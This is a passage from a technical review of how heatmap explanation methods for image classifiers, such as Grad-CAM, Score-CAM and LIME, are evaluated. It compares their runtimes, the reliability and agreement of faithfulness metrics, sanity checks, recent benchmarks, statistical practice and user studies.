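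*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tests explanation methods on networks that are invariant by construction, so any failure must come from the explanation. Some methods failed. Methods that use a reference image, such as integrated gradients, are guaranteed to respond correctly only if the transformation leaves the reference unchanged. For example, a black reference meets this condition for a flip, unlike a photograph with a tree on the left.

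Most classifiers are not invariant by construction. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises the usual tests for assuming that the network treats similar-looking images alike, and argues that a heatmap method's score shouldn't depend on how robust the classifier is. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) partly addresses this by dividing the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the image, in the network's internal features or in its output. If the map changes by 60%, the image by 5% and the features by 40%, the ratio is 12 for the image but 1.5 for the features, which suggests that the map followed a real change inside the network. The ratio can't show whether the map changed in the right way. Percentage changes are also hard to use with CAMs, because many of their cells are zero and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

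*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes the same ambiguity when the network changes instead of the image. After further training, a medical classifier can be as accurate as before while its heatmaps highlight different regions. The paper argues that a single heatmap method can't show whether the network or the method caused the change, and that any claim of stability should name the method used. Agreement between several methods would be better evidence, provided they don't share a weakness. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, for example, both rely on gradients at the same layer.

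A deletion test on both versions of the image can help separate the two causes. In the four-region example, brightening multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so A still matters most. Deleting regions from the brightened image in the old map's order lowers the score faster than deleting them in the new map's order, so the error was in the explanation. In the example with two competing cues, the new map's order would lower the brightened image's score faster, because the classifier had switched cues.

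## Runtime of the explanation and of its evaluation

A stability test needs a new heatmap for every altered image, which takes minutes with Grad-CAM but can take hours with Score-CAM. Most of the difference comes from how often each method runs the classifier. A forward pass computes the class scores for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradients of a score. Published runtimes also depend on hardware and code, so those for the same methods can differ by more than a factor of ten between two studies.

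### Counting network passes

The table shows the computation for one image on a ResNet50, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps (channels) of 7 by 7 cells. A partial pass runs only the layers between these feature maps and the class score.

| Method | Full forward passes | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 | none |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 partial backward pass |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 | a matrix decomposition |
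| ReciproCAM | 1 | 49 partial forward passes |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 2,048 partial forward passes |
| Score-CAM | about 2,050 | none |
| RISE | thousands, one per mask | none |

Grad-CAM's backward pass is short because it stops at the feature maps, as *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining face recognition, points out. Score-CAM masks the image, so every mask needs a full forward pass. Ablation-CAM changes a feature map inside the network and can run only the layers after it. This difference may explain why *Cluster-CAM* reports a runtime of 2.206 for Ablation-CAM and 4.647 for Score-CAM, although it counts 256 passes for each. The paper gives no unit, but the runtimes must be in seconds, since 256 passes in 4.6 milliseconds would take 18 microseconds each.

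On a ResNet50, Ablation-CAM can avoid even the partial passes. The network's logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages $\bar A^k$, so removing map $k$ lowers the logit by exactly $w_k^c\bar A^k$. A single forward pass is therefore enough to compute the effect of removing each of the 2,048 maps.

Eigen-CAM's extra computation is finding the first principal component of the feature maps, which form a matrix with $N$ rows, one per cell, and $C$ columns, one per channel. One way is to compute the $C\times C$ covariance matrix and decompose it, which takes a number of operations proportional to $C^3$. A thin singular value decomposition of the original matrix takes about $NC\min(N,C)$ operations. The last layer of an EfficientNet-B1 at 240 by 240 pixels has 64 cells and 1,280 channels, so $C^3$ is 2.1 billion and $NC\min(N,C)$ is 5.2 million, a factor of 400.

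*SVD-Fusion CAM* computed Eigen-CAM the slower way and measured 4,025 milliseconds, 4.4 times as long as Grad-CAM. In the same experiment, the single-layer version of the paper's own method, which includes a thin decomposition of a gradient matrix of the same size, took only 52 milliseconds longer than Grad-CAM. The factor of 4.4 is therefore due to this implementation of Eigen-CAM, and a better one would probably run about as fast as Grad-CAM.

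### Getting by with fewer passes

Testing several feature maps together can speed up Score-CAM. Group-CAM divides the maps into groups and uses each group as one mask. Cluster-CAM clusters similar maps, averages each cluster and runs the classifier on the image masked by each average. Ablation-CAM++, described in a review by Eshghi and colleagues, groups the maps recursively before removing them.

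With six clusters, Cluster-CAM cut the number of passes 43-fold, from 256 to 6, but cut the time only 12-fold, to 0.382 seconds. At Score-CAM's rate of 18 milliseconds a pass, six passes would take 0.11 seconds. The remaining 0.27 seconds probably goes to clustering and other work that doesn't depend on the number of passes.

Cluster-CAM also produces a different map from Score-CAM. It takes the cluster with the highest class score and subtracts a share of the lowest-scoring cluster, ignoring the others. In its example images, the highlighted region changed noticeably with the number of clusters. Evidence about the quality of Score-CAM's maps therefore doesn't apply to Cluster-CAM's faster maps.

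ReciproCAM perturbs positions instead of channels. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) explains that it keeps one cell of all the feature maps, sets the other cells to zero and runs the remaining layers. The resulting class score shows how important that cell is. A 7 by 7 grid needs only 49 runs, and little of the network is left to run after the last convolutional layer. Byun and Lee (2024), in *ReciproCAM*, report that the method is 148 times faster than Score-CAM. Its composite score, ADCC, was 1.78% to 3.72% better on ResNets and 1.39% worse on VGG-16, though maps that contain no information can also score well on ADCC.

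### Why two measurements disagree

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) found Score-CAM 147 times slower than Grad-CAM, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* found it only 8.2 times slower. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports times in milliseconds, which the table converts to seconds to match *Fusion-CAM*. The channel counts are the standard ones for each network.

| | *Fusion-CAM* | *SVD-Fusion CAM* |
|---|---|---|
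| Network | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B1 |
| Channels | 2,048 | 1,280 |
| Image width | 224 pixels | 240 pixels |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | NVIDIA 1080 Ti | NVIDIA T4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.023 s | 0.916 s |
| Score-CAM | 3.378 s | 7.496 s |
| Score-CAM, per channel | 0.0016 s | 0.0059 s |

The two factors differ 18-fold, and the number of channels accounts for only a factor of 1.6. Hardware can't explain the rest, because a slower chip should slow both methods by a similar factor. The T4 experiment took about twice as long for Score-CAM but 40 times as long for Grad-CAM.

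A fixed cost for every image would produce this pattern. If the fixed cost is $a$, each pass takes $b$ and Score-CAM needs $n$ passes, the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{a+nb}{a+b}.$$

If each pass takes 2 milliseconds, a method with 2,048 passes takes 342 times as long as a method with one pass when both have a fixed overhead of 10 milliseconds, and 5.5 times as long when the overhead is 900 milliseconds. Most of the 916 milliseconds for Grad-CAM on the T4 was probably software overhead, for example from rebuilding part of the model for each image. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights every cell separately, also took 916 milliseconds on the T4. In *CAMBench-QR* (2025), a benchmark that uses images of QR codes, LayerCAM took 4.1 milliseconds on a ResNet-50.

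Even the factor of 147 is far below the 2,048 expected from the number of passes. A GPU can process many masked images in one batch, while a single image leaves much of it idle. In the measurements by Dekdegue and colleagues, a masked image took 1.6 milliseconds on average and the single image for Grad-CAM took 23 milliseconds. They don't report the batch size, which can greatly affect runtime. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* reports that RISE took 50.8 seconds per image on a V100 GPU with one mask at a time and 4.2 seconds with batches of 100. Sobol, another masking method, went from 79.2 to 2.4 seconds, so it was slower than RISE with one mask at a time but faster with the larger batches.

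Some methods are hard to run in batches. The paper's own method, MHE, makes each new mask by altering the last one it accepted, so it needs the classifier's result before it can continue. It took 61.5 seconds per image. The paper suggests testing several candidate masks at each step to reduce the runtime.

In *F-CAM*, Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) timed Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on three networks, using the same P100 GPU. Score-CAM was 247 times slower than Grad-CAM on VGG16, 161 times slower on InceptionV3 and 335 times slower on ResNet50, so the ratio between the two methods depends on the network. Pass counts work better for comparing methods that spend nearly all their time on similar passes. SS-CAM, for example, repeats Score-CAM's masking with 35 noisy variations. Score-CAM took 9.3 seconds on ResNet50, and multiplying that by 35 gives an estimate of 5 minutes and 26 seconds for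 SS-CAM, close to the measured 5 minutes and 49 seconds.

### What a runtime report must state

For others to interpret a runtime, the report should give:

- the network, the layer, and the number of channels or masks;
- the GPU, the software and the image size, since doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the work in the convolutional layers;
- the batch size;
- the number of warm-up runs before timing began, because the first images often take longer while the software loads and chooses its routines;
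- whether the timer waited for the GPU to finish;
- which steps the time includes, such as the first forward pass and the enlargement of the map;
- peak memory use;
- one-off costs, such as the calibration that NObSP needs or the training of an explainer;
- the unit, the number of images and the spread of the times.

Waiting for the GPU matters because a program usually continues after sending work to it, so a timer can stop before the calculation finishes. Belharbi and colleagues describe their conditions more fully than most, including an idle GPU and the number and size of the feature maps, but their time for the original CAM on VGG16 is only 0.2 milliseconds. A forward pass through a standard VGG16 takes about 31 billion arithmetic operations, and a P100 performs roughly 10 trillion a second, so the pass alone should take around 3 milliseconds. The measurement probably excluded the forward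 pass or ended before it finished.

The spread of the measured times shows which differences are meaningful. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports an overhead of 3% over Grad-CAM, or 28 milliseconds, for the version of its method that combines several layers. The times varied between images with a standard deviation of 140 to 190 milliseconds, so an average over 30 images has a standard error of about 30 milliseconds. The single-layer version was slightly slower, although it does less work. Dekdegue and colleagues' times for Score-CAM range from 1.94 seconds on one set of leaf images to 4.11 seconds on another. The network and image size were the same, so something other than the number of passes must have changed.

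Total runtimes can also be misleading. *FAME* lists 366 seconds for Grad-CAM, but this is the total for 700 pairs of faces, or about half a second per pair.

If an explainer takes 10 hours to train and then replaces Score-CAM, saving 3.35 seconds per image, it saves time overall only after about 10,700 images. Belharbi and colleagues added a trained decoder to the classifier that produces full-size maps in a single forward pass. It took 18.5 milliseconds on the ResNet50, compared with 27.8 for Grad-CAM. However, they trained it to locate whole objects, so its maps may mark parts of an object that the classifier ignores.

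### What the metrics cost to run

Testing a heatmap can take far more computation than making it. A deletion test with 1,000 images, 100 steps, five heatmap methods and three replacement values takes

$$1{,}000\times100\times5\times3=1.5\text{ million}$$

forward passes. The table compares this with other tests on 1,000 images, leaving out the cost of the original maps. The stability test uses ten altered versions of each image.

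| Test | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity, five methods | 0 |
| Average Drop, five methods | 6,000 |
| Deletion, five methods, one replacement | 500,000 |
| Deletion, five methods, three replacements | 1.5 million |
| Deletion and insertion, five methods, three replacements | 3 million |
| Stability, Grad-CAM only | 10,000 |
| Stability, Score-CAM only, on a ResNet50 | 20.5 million |

Score-CAM's masked images took 1.6 milliseconds each on the 1080 Ti. At that rate, 1.5 million passes take about 41 minutes. Running them one at a time, at 23 milliseconds each, would take 9.6 hours. Adding a random order as a control takes as long as adding a sixth method.

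A deletion test takes the same time for every method, but a stability test reruns the method, so its runtime depends on how fast the method is. The 10,000 extra maps would take about 4 minutes with Grad-CAM and 9.4 hours with Score-CAM. The coherency part of ADCC and ARCC also needs a second map for each image, which doubles the time needed to generate Score-CAM's maps.

Removing whole patches, one for each cell of a 7 by 7 map, reduces the 1.5 million passes to 735,000. A replacement value that is slow to compute can cancel out the time this saves. If an image generator needs one second to fill the holes, 500,000 fills take almost six days.

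Retraining takes much more computation. A common training schedule for ImageNet goes through its 1.28 million images 90 times, or 115 million images, and ROAR repeats this training 25 times per method. At the speeds Dekdegue and colleagues measured, making the heatmaps for the training images would take another 8 hours with Grad-CAM or 50 days with Score-CAM.

### When runtime should decide

Speed can rule out a method when someone is waiting for the map or when there are many images. A video system that explains 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame. On the 1080 Ti, Grad-CAM would just meet that limit, while Score-CAM would take a hundred times longer than the limit allows. For an audit of a million images, the same GPU would need about 6 hours with Grad-CAM and 39 days with Score-CAM. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to look at 100 images, because Score-CAM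 can produce those maps in under six minutes.

Runtime mattered in *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025), which explains a classifier that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides. The slides are so large that software has to cut them into tiles, and occlusion, the explanation method the team had been using, needs many forward passes for each tile. On a test slide with 1,499 tiles, occlusion took 26.9 minutes and HiResCAM took 2.2 minutes. Occlusion also used 36,308 megabytes of GPU memory and HiResCAM used 1,578, so a 48-gigabyte card can hold one occlusion process or about 30 HiResCAM processes.

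After the switch, the time for all 87 slides fell by a factor of 40, from 3.3 days to 2 hours, compared with a factor of 12 for the test slide. The researchers used their own implementation of HiResCAM in the final system, which may account for much of the additional gain.

Krebs and colleagues considered other results as well as speed when choosing a method. The CAM methods also did better than occlusion on ROAD. A pathologist reviewed maps from HiResCAM and the original CAM for all 87 slides and found that both detected the cancer patterns, but that HiResCAM's sensitivity to two of them led to many more false positives. The original CAM was twice as fast as HiResCAM, so they chose HiResCAM based on the other results.

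A slower method may not give better maps. On ImageNet, Dekdegue and colleagues subtracted deletion scores from insertion scores and got 46.2 percentage points for XGrad-CAM, which took 0.027 seconds per image, and 43.8 for Score-CAM, which took 4.0 seconds. On PASCAL VOC, Score-CAM scored higher, with 55.7 against XGrad-CAM's 49.9. Equally fast methods can also differ greatly in quality. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM both took 916 milliseconds on the T4, but when the researchers replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.92 for LayerCAM and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. LayerCAM's maps therefore depended much less on what the classifier had learned.

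## Whether the metrics are reliable and agree with one another

The metrics used to choose a heatmap method by quality may themselves be faulty. A good metric should rank methods similarly on different images, agree with other metrics that measure the same property, and give a broken explanation a bad score.

### Agreement between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the heatmap methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is

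$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, it equals the average rank correlation between the rankings from two images.

The experiment used a small CNN and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It compared four heatmap methods, none of them a CAM, with an edge detector as a control. One metric was AOPC, the average drop in the class score, computed over the first 100 of the 1,024 pixels to be replaced. The other, called faithfulness, correlates each pixel's saliency with the drop in the class score when only that pixel changes. The alpha values in the table are for pixels replaced with the mean colour.

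| Metric | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Researchers often call a measure unreliable if its alpha is below 0.65, and even the highest value was only 0.48. That value was partly due to the edge detector, which raised alpha because it consistently ranked low. Alpha values from studies that tested different sets of methods are therefore hard to compare.

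The alpha threshold of 0.65 is stricter than it may seem. With two methods and many images, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which one of the methods wins. A method that wins on 80% of the images gives an alpha of 0.36, and it has to win on about 90% to reach 0.65.

An average over a dataset can still be informative when alpha is low. Suppose one method beats another on 60% of 1,000 images. Alpha is only 0.04, but the standard error of the 60% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. Tomsett and colleagues likewise found very narrow confidence intervals around the averages despite a wide spread between images. Such an average can justify a default method for a large batch of similar images, but a doctor can't use it to decide which of two maps is better for a particular X-ray.

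Alpha also depends on the network and the images. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged photographs in two-by-two mosaics, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. Their precision metric is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two photographs from the explained class. With eight methods on a ResNet50, the metric's alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 for randomly mixed ImageNet classes and 0.25 for two similar breeds of mountain dog. On a VGG11, it was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14.

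A high alpha doesn't show that a metric measures the right thing. For four methods that can assign negative saliency, Fresz and colleagues also computed sensitivity, the share of absolute saliency on the correct photographs that is positive. On the ResNet50, its alpha was highest for the mountain dogs, at 0.98, even though those mosaics were chosen because the two breeds are so hard to tell apart. Alpha is probably high because some methods produce hardly any negative values. These methods score close to 1 on every image, wherever they place saliency, so the ranking is stable but is weak evidence of their quality.

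### Agreement between metrics

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for metrics that duplicate one another. They computed 14 metrics for nine heatmap methods and three dummy methods (random values, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre). They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

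They averaged each metric's scores over the images, then compared how two metrics ranked the 12 methods. They used Kendall's tau, which, without ties, is the share of method pairs that both metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means 95% of the pairs are in the same order.

| Pair of metrics | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
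|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity to noise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Randomising the weights and randomising the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Reporting entropy as well as the Gini index therefore adds little. Agreement was weakest among the six faithfulness metrics, the type researchers use most. No pair of them correlated significantly in all three settings, and Stassin and colleagues also found that the rankings changed with the replacement value.

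This doesn't prove that the faithfulness metrics are unrelated. With 12 methods and a correction for 15 comparisons, tau has to reach roughly 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss moderate agreement.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs and correlated pairs of metrics across the images, separately for each method. After they adjusted every metric so that higher was better, the correlations between insertion and deletion were −0.64 to −0.72 on a ResNet-50. They concluded that the two metrics imply opposite standards for a good explanation.

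A simpler explanation for much of this result is that a low starting score reduces both the insertion area and the deletion area, whatever the map. In the four-region example, lowering that score from 0.95 to 0.40 reduces the insertion area from 0.6625 to 0.279, so insertion seems to get worse while deletion seems to improve. Starting scores probably varied widely in this experiment, because Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the correct class even for the 24% of images that the network misclassified.

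The same problem affects two of Vandersmissen and Oramas's other findings. Versions of the deletion test with different replacement values and region sizes had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, and deletion and ROAD had correlations of 0.70 to 0.93. They therefore suggest that a simple deletion test may be an acceptable substitute for the slower ROAD. But the class score of each image could produce high correlations even if the two tests ranked the methods differently. A better analysis would subtract one method's score from another's on each image and correlate these differences, which removes most of the effect of the image.

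Their sparsity experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same maps before and after blurring. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad produce maps of scattered points, and blurring these maps adds no information about the classifier. In the table, ROAD is the class score after removing the most relevant pixels. The pointing game is the share of images in which the most salient pixel lies inside the object's box.

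| Metric | Integrated gradients | Blurred | SmoothGrad | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 96.85% | 44.99% | 96.99% | 49.11% |
| ROAD (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.185 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.72% | 82.12% | 89.45% | 88.96% |

On ROAD, the blur moved SmoothGrad from last to third of the eight methods, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.201. Its insertion score also improved clearly, while its deletion score got slightly worse. Two metrics can therefore rank a CAM and a gradient method differently because one favours broad maps and the other scattered ones. Stassin and colleagues recommend using faithfulness metrics to compare methods whose maps look similar, such as several CAMs.

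Metrics still disagree when they are compared using averages over the same images. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, SHAP and gradient times input ranked high when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but fell behind even the edge detector when the least relevant were removed first. Fresz and colleagues compared rankings by eye and found that their metrics usually ranked different methods first.

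### Detecting a broken explanation

The best-known way to produce a broken explanation is to destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this weight-randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, with a new heatmap each time.
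4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A saliency map that hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized can't depend much on the training. Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed this check, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it. A related check keeps the network intact and changes the class being explained.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can distort the result of the sanity check that compares the maps of a trained and a random network. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, for example, both maps may mark the object because there is nothing else to mark.

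Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. Channels with strong activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a correct explanation should keep some of its original shape. This matters for CAMs because randomising only the final weights changes how the method combines the feature maps but not the maps.

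The check also gives good scores to maps that change for no reason. In the experiment by Stassin and colleagues, the random dummy method ranked well because it produced a new map every time. The check can therefore detect a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

Deliberately bad explanations can be used to test metrics as well as explanation methods. A saliency map from a randomised network explains the original network badly, so a faithfulness metric should score it worse than the original map. Stassin and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics with three dummy maps and found no metric that consistently ranked all three near the bottom. On the ResNet-50, two deletion tests gave random values a good rank.

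*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes MetaQuantus, a tool from the team behind the Quantus library that makes this kind of testing systematic. The tool alters either the images or the network's weights, recomputes the heatmaps and scores them again. After a small change that doesn't affect the predictions, a metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay nearly the same. After a disruptive change, the scores should differ clearly and get worse. MetaQuantus combines the results into one number between 0 and 1.

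Even this test can be misleading. If a disruptive change lowers the class score, the deletion area also falls, even when the map stays the same. This looks like an improvement, but the large change in the metric reflects only the lower class score. The separate results are therefore more informative than the combined number.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP (a network trained to match images with text). For each dataset and network, they ranked the methods on six metrics of faithfulness, localisation and stability, and averaged the ranks.

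The methods' rankings varied by model and dataset. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked near the bottom on the transformer. Grad-CAM's average rank on the ResNet-50 was 2.67 for ImageNet but 7.78 for computed tomography (CT) scans.

An average rank can hide large differences in how a method ranks on individual metrics. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, of the 11 methods tested on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165).

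The exact ranks may not be reliable. The supplement gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 for the same test, not 2.67, and puts guided backpropagation first with 3.83. Two of the six metrics also have identical values for every method in that test. One is supposed to measure the class probability and the other whether the prediction is correct, so one of the columns is probably a copy. Counting it only once changes Grad-CAM's average to 5.2 and moves it from second place to joint third. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to the same class, and the copied metric was 0.500 for every method.

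*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using three datasets and two networks. The results show why guided backpropagation's first place by average rank should be treated with caution. On a ResNet-50, its maps for two different classes had an average structural similarity of 0.98, so they barely depended on the class being explained. It still scored 0.837 on the pointing game, where a method can do well simply by tracing the outlines of objects, but its faithfulness correlation was almost zero.

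Kavak and Wachinger's new method averages integrated gradients over 16 reference images of random noise. It ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. No other method in these two benchmarks came as close to ranking first on every metric, but the ranking leaves out three methods that were run only on the ResNet-50. One of these, Guided Grad-CAM, scored higher than the new method on all three localisation metrics on that network. Guided Grad-CAM was also the only method related to Grad-CAM in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that the new method beats ordinary CAMs.

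The choice of replacement value may also have helped the new method. All the faithfulness tests replaced pixels with the dataset's mean colour, and the noise images average to a mid-grey close to that colour. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients gives the best deletion order when its reference matches the replacement value. Ordinary integrated gradients started from black and had a deletion score of 0.264, compared with 0.090 for the new method. Repeating the test with black as the replacement value would show how much of this gap comes from the match.

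### Statistics for a results table

Testers should score every method on the same images. If Grad-CAM produces an empty map for one image, dropping that image only for Grad-CAM gives it a different and possibly easier test. The tester should either drop the image for all methods or decide in advance what score an empty map gets.

Using the same images also allows a paired analysis, which removes much of the variation caused by easy and difficult images. A paired confidence interval can be computed by resampling, a technique known as the bootstrap:

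1. For each image, subtract one method's score from the other's.
2. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and average their differences.
3. Repeat step 2 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose two methods differ by 0.01 on average over 1,000 images, each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8. Treating the two sets as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.008 to 0.028, which includes zero. Pairing the scores by image narrows the interval to about 0.002 to 0.018, which excludes zero.

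These intervals account only for the random choice of images. Adding more ImageNet photographs to a test on a ResNet-50 would not show that SmoothGrad does badly on a transformer. Testers therefore need separate results for each network, and they need to test several networks to support a claim about heatmap methods in general.

Eleven methods form 55 pairs, so comparing every pair on six metrics takes 330 tests. If there were no real differences, about 16 of these tests would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. Holm's correction, used by Stassin and colleagues and by Kavak and Wachinger, limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first result passes and the second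 fails, so the third isn't significant either, although it is below its limit of 0.05.

Kavak and Wachinger compared their method with a variant that uses a single noise image and averages over different paths from it. In 48 tests, their method was significantly better in 40, worse in one, and not detectably different in seven. Evidence that two methods are equal requires the whole confidence interval for their difference to lie within a range that the tester considers negligible, so failing to detect a difference isn't enough.

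A detectable difference can still be too small to matter. In the example with 1,000 images, if the differences follow a bell curve, the better method scores better on only about 53% of them. A developer who looks at one map at a time would hardly notice the difference, and a faster or more stable method might be the better choice.

The gap between two methods is easier to judge as a share of one method's lead over the random control. In the deletion test on hand signs, the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ was 22% of Grad-CAM's lead over the control. A gap of 0.001 would have been less than 1% of that lead, and a different replacement value or step size could easily reverse a gap that small.

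## Whether good scores mean useful explanations

A heatmap method can clearly and consistently outperform others on a metric without helping anyone who looks at its maps. Testing whether the maps help requires an experiment with people. Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI include one, according to *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a paper on explanations for vision transformers.

### Usefulness depends on the task

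Researchers have measured usefulness with several tasks:

- predicting the classifier's output for a new image, after studying heatmaps for other images;
- judging whether a particular prediction is right;
- finding a shortcut, such as a hospital tag, that the classifier relies on;
- making a decision, such as a diagnosis, more accurately or faster than without the map.

A map that helps with one task may be useless for another. If it marks the snow behind a husky, it can help a developer find a shortcut, but it won't help anyone identify the breed. People also have different questions about a prediction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that existing metrics almost exclusively measure how salient pixels affect the score of a single class. Someone who wants to know why the classifier chose husky over wolf needs a map of the difference between the two classes, and a good deletion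 score for husky doesn't show that a map captures that difference.

People may prefer a map without doing better with it. In a test of *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that a heatmap left visible and had to name the object. They succeeded 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with the paper's method, yet they chose the paper's method as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. Success at naming the object is also weak evidence about the classifier, because a map that leaves more of the photograph visible makes the object easier to recognise.

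*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. Trusting a wrong classification is harmful, so an average trust rating over right and wrong classifications can't show whether the map helped.

### Reactions, abilities and metrics compared

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured user reactions, user abilities and mathematical metrics in one experiment. They compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, which hides random segments of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the class score. The final sample was 168 graduates in information or communication technology, and the analyses used 166. Each person worked with only one method.

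After an introduction, comprehension questions and two examples, participants completed 12 trials, each about one ImageNet class. In each trial, they saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class's images a ResNet50 classified correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs the model would classify correctly. At the end of the study, they rated their satisfaction and trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

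| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
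| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy (lower is more concise) | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness (higher is more concise) | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Saliency inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Monotonicity here is the correlation between the saliency values and the class probability as pixels are restored. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than those with LIME or guided backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group and fewer than the guided backpropagation group, though the second difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

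Guided backpropagation did best on the metrics but was not the method that helped people most. By the paper's count, it had the best value on four of the seven metrics. The count should probably be five, because the paper treats low sparseness as concise. It computed sparseness with Quantus, which uses the Gini index, so a higher value means a more concise map.

The experiment doesn't show that any of the maps helped, because no group worked without one. Someone who called every prediction correct might even have beaten all three groups. A ResNet50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, that person would have been wrong only about 24% of the time. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also come from how the maps were presented. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation's map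 had no photograph behind it. However, every group also saw the original photographs above the maps.

Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. That advice is hard to accept, because the method fails the weight-randomisation check and its maps barely depend on the class. Its good scores reflect the choice of metrics more than its faithfulness.

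They also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Lower (better) deletion scores went with smaller estimation errors for guided backpropagation and LIME, and more saliency inside the object's box went with smaller errors for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, however, less stable maps went with better estimates, even though less stable maps score worse.

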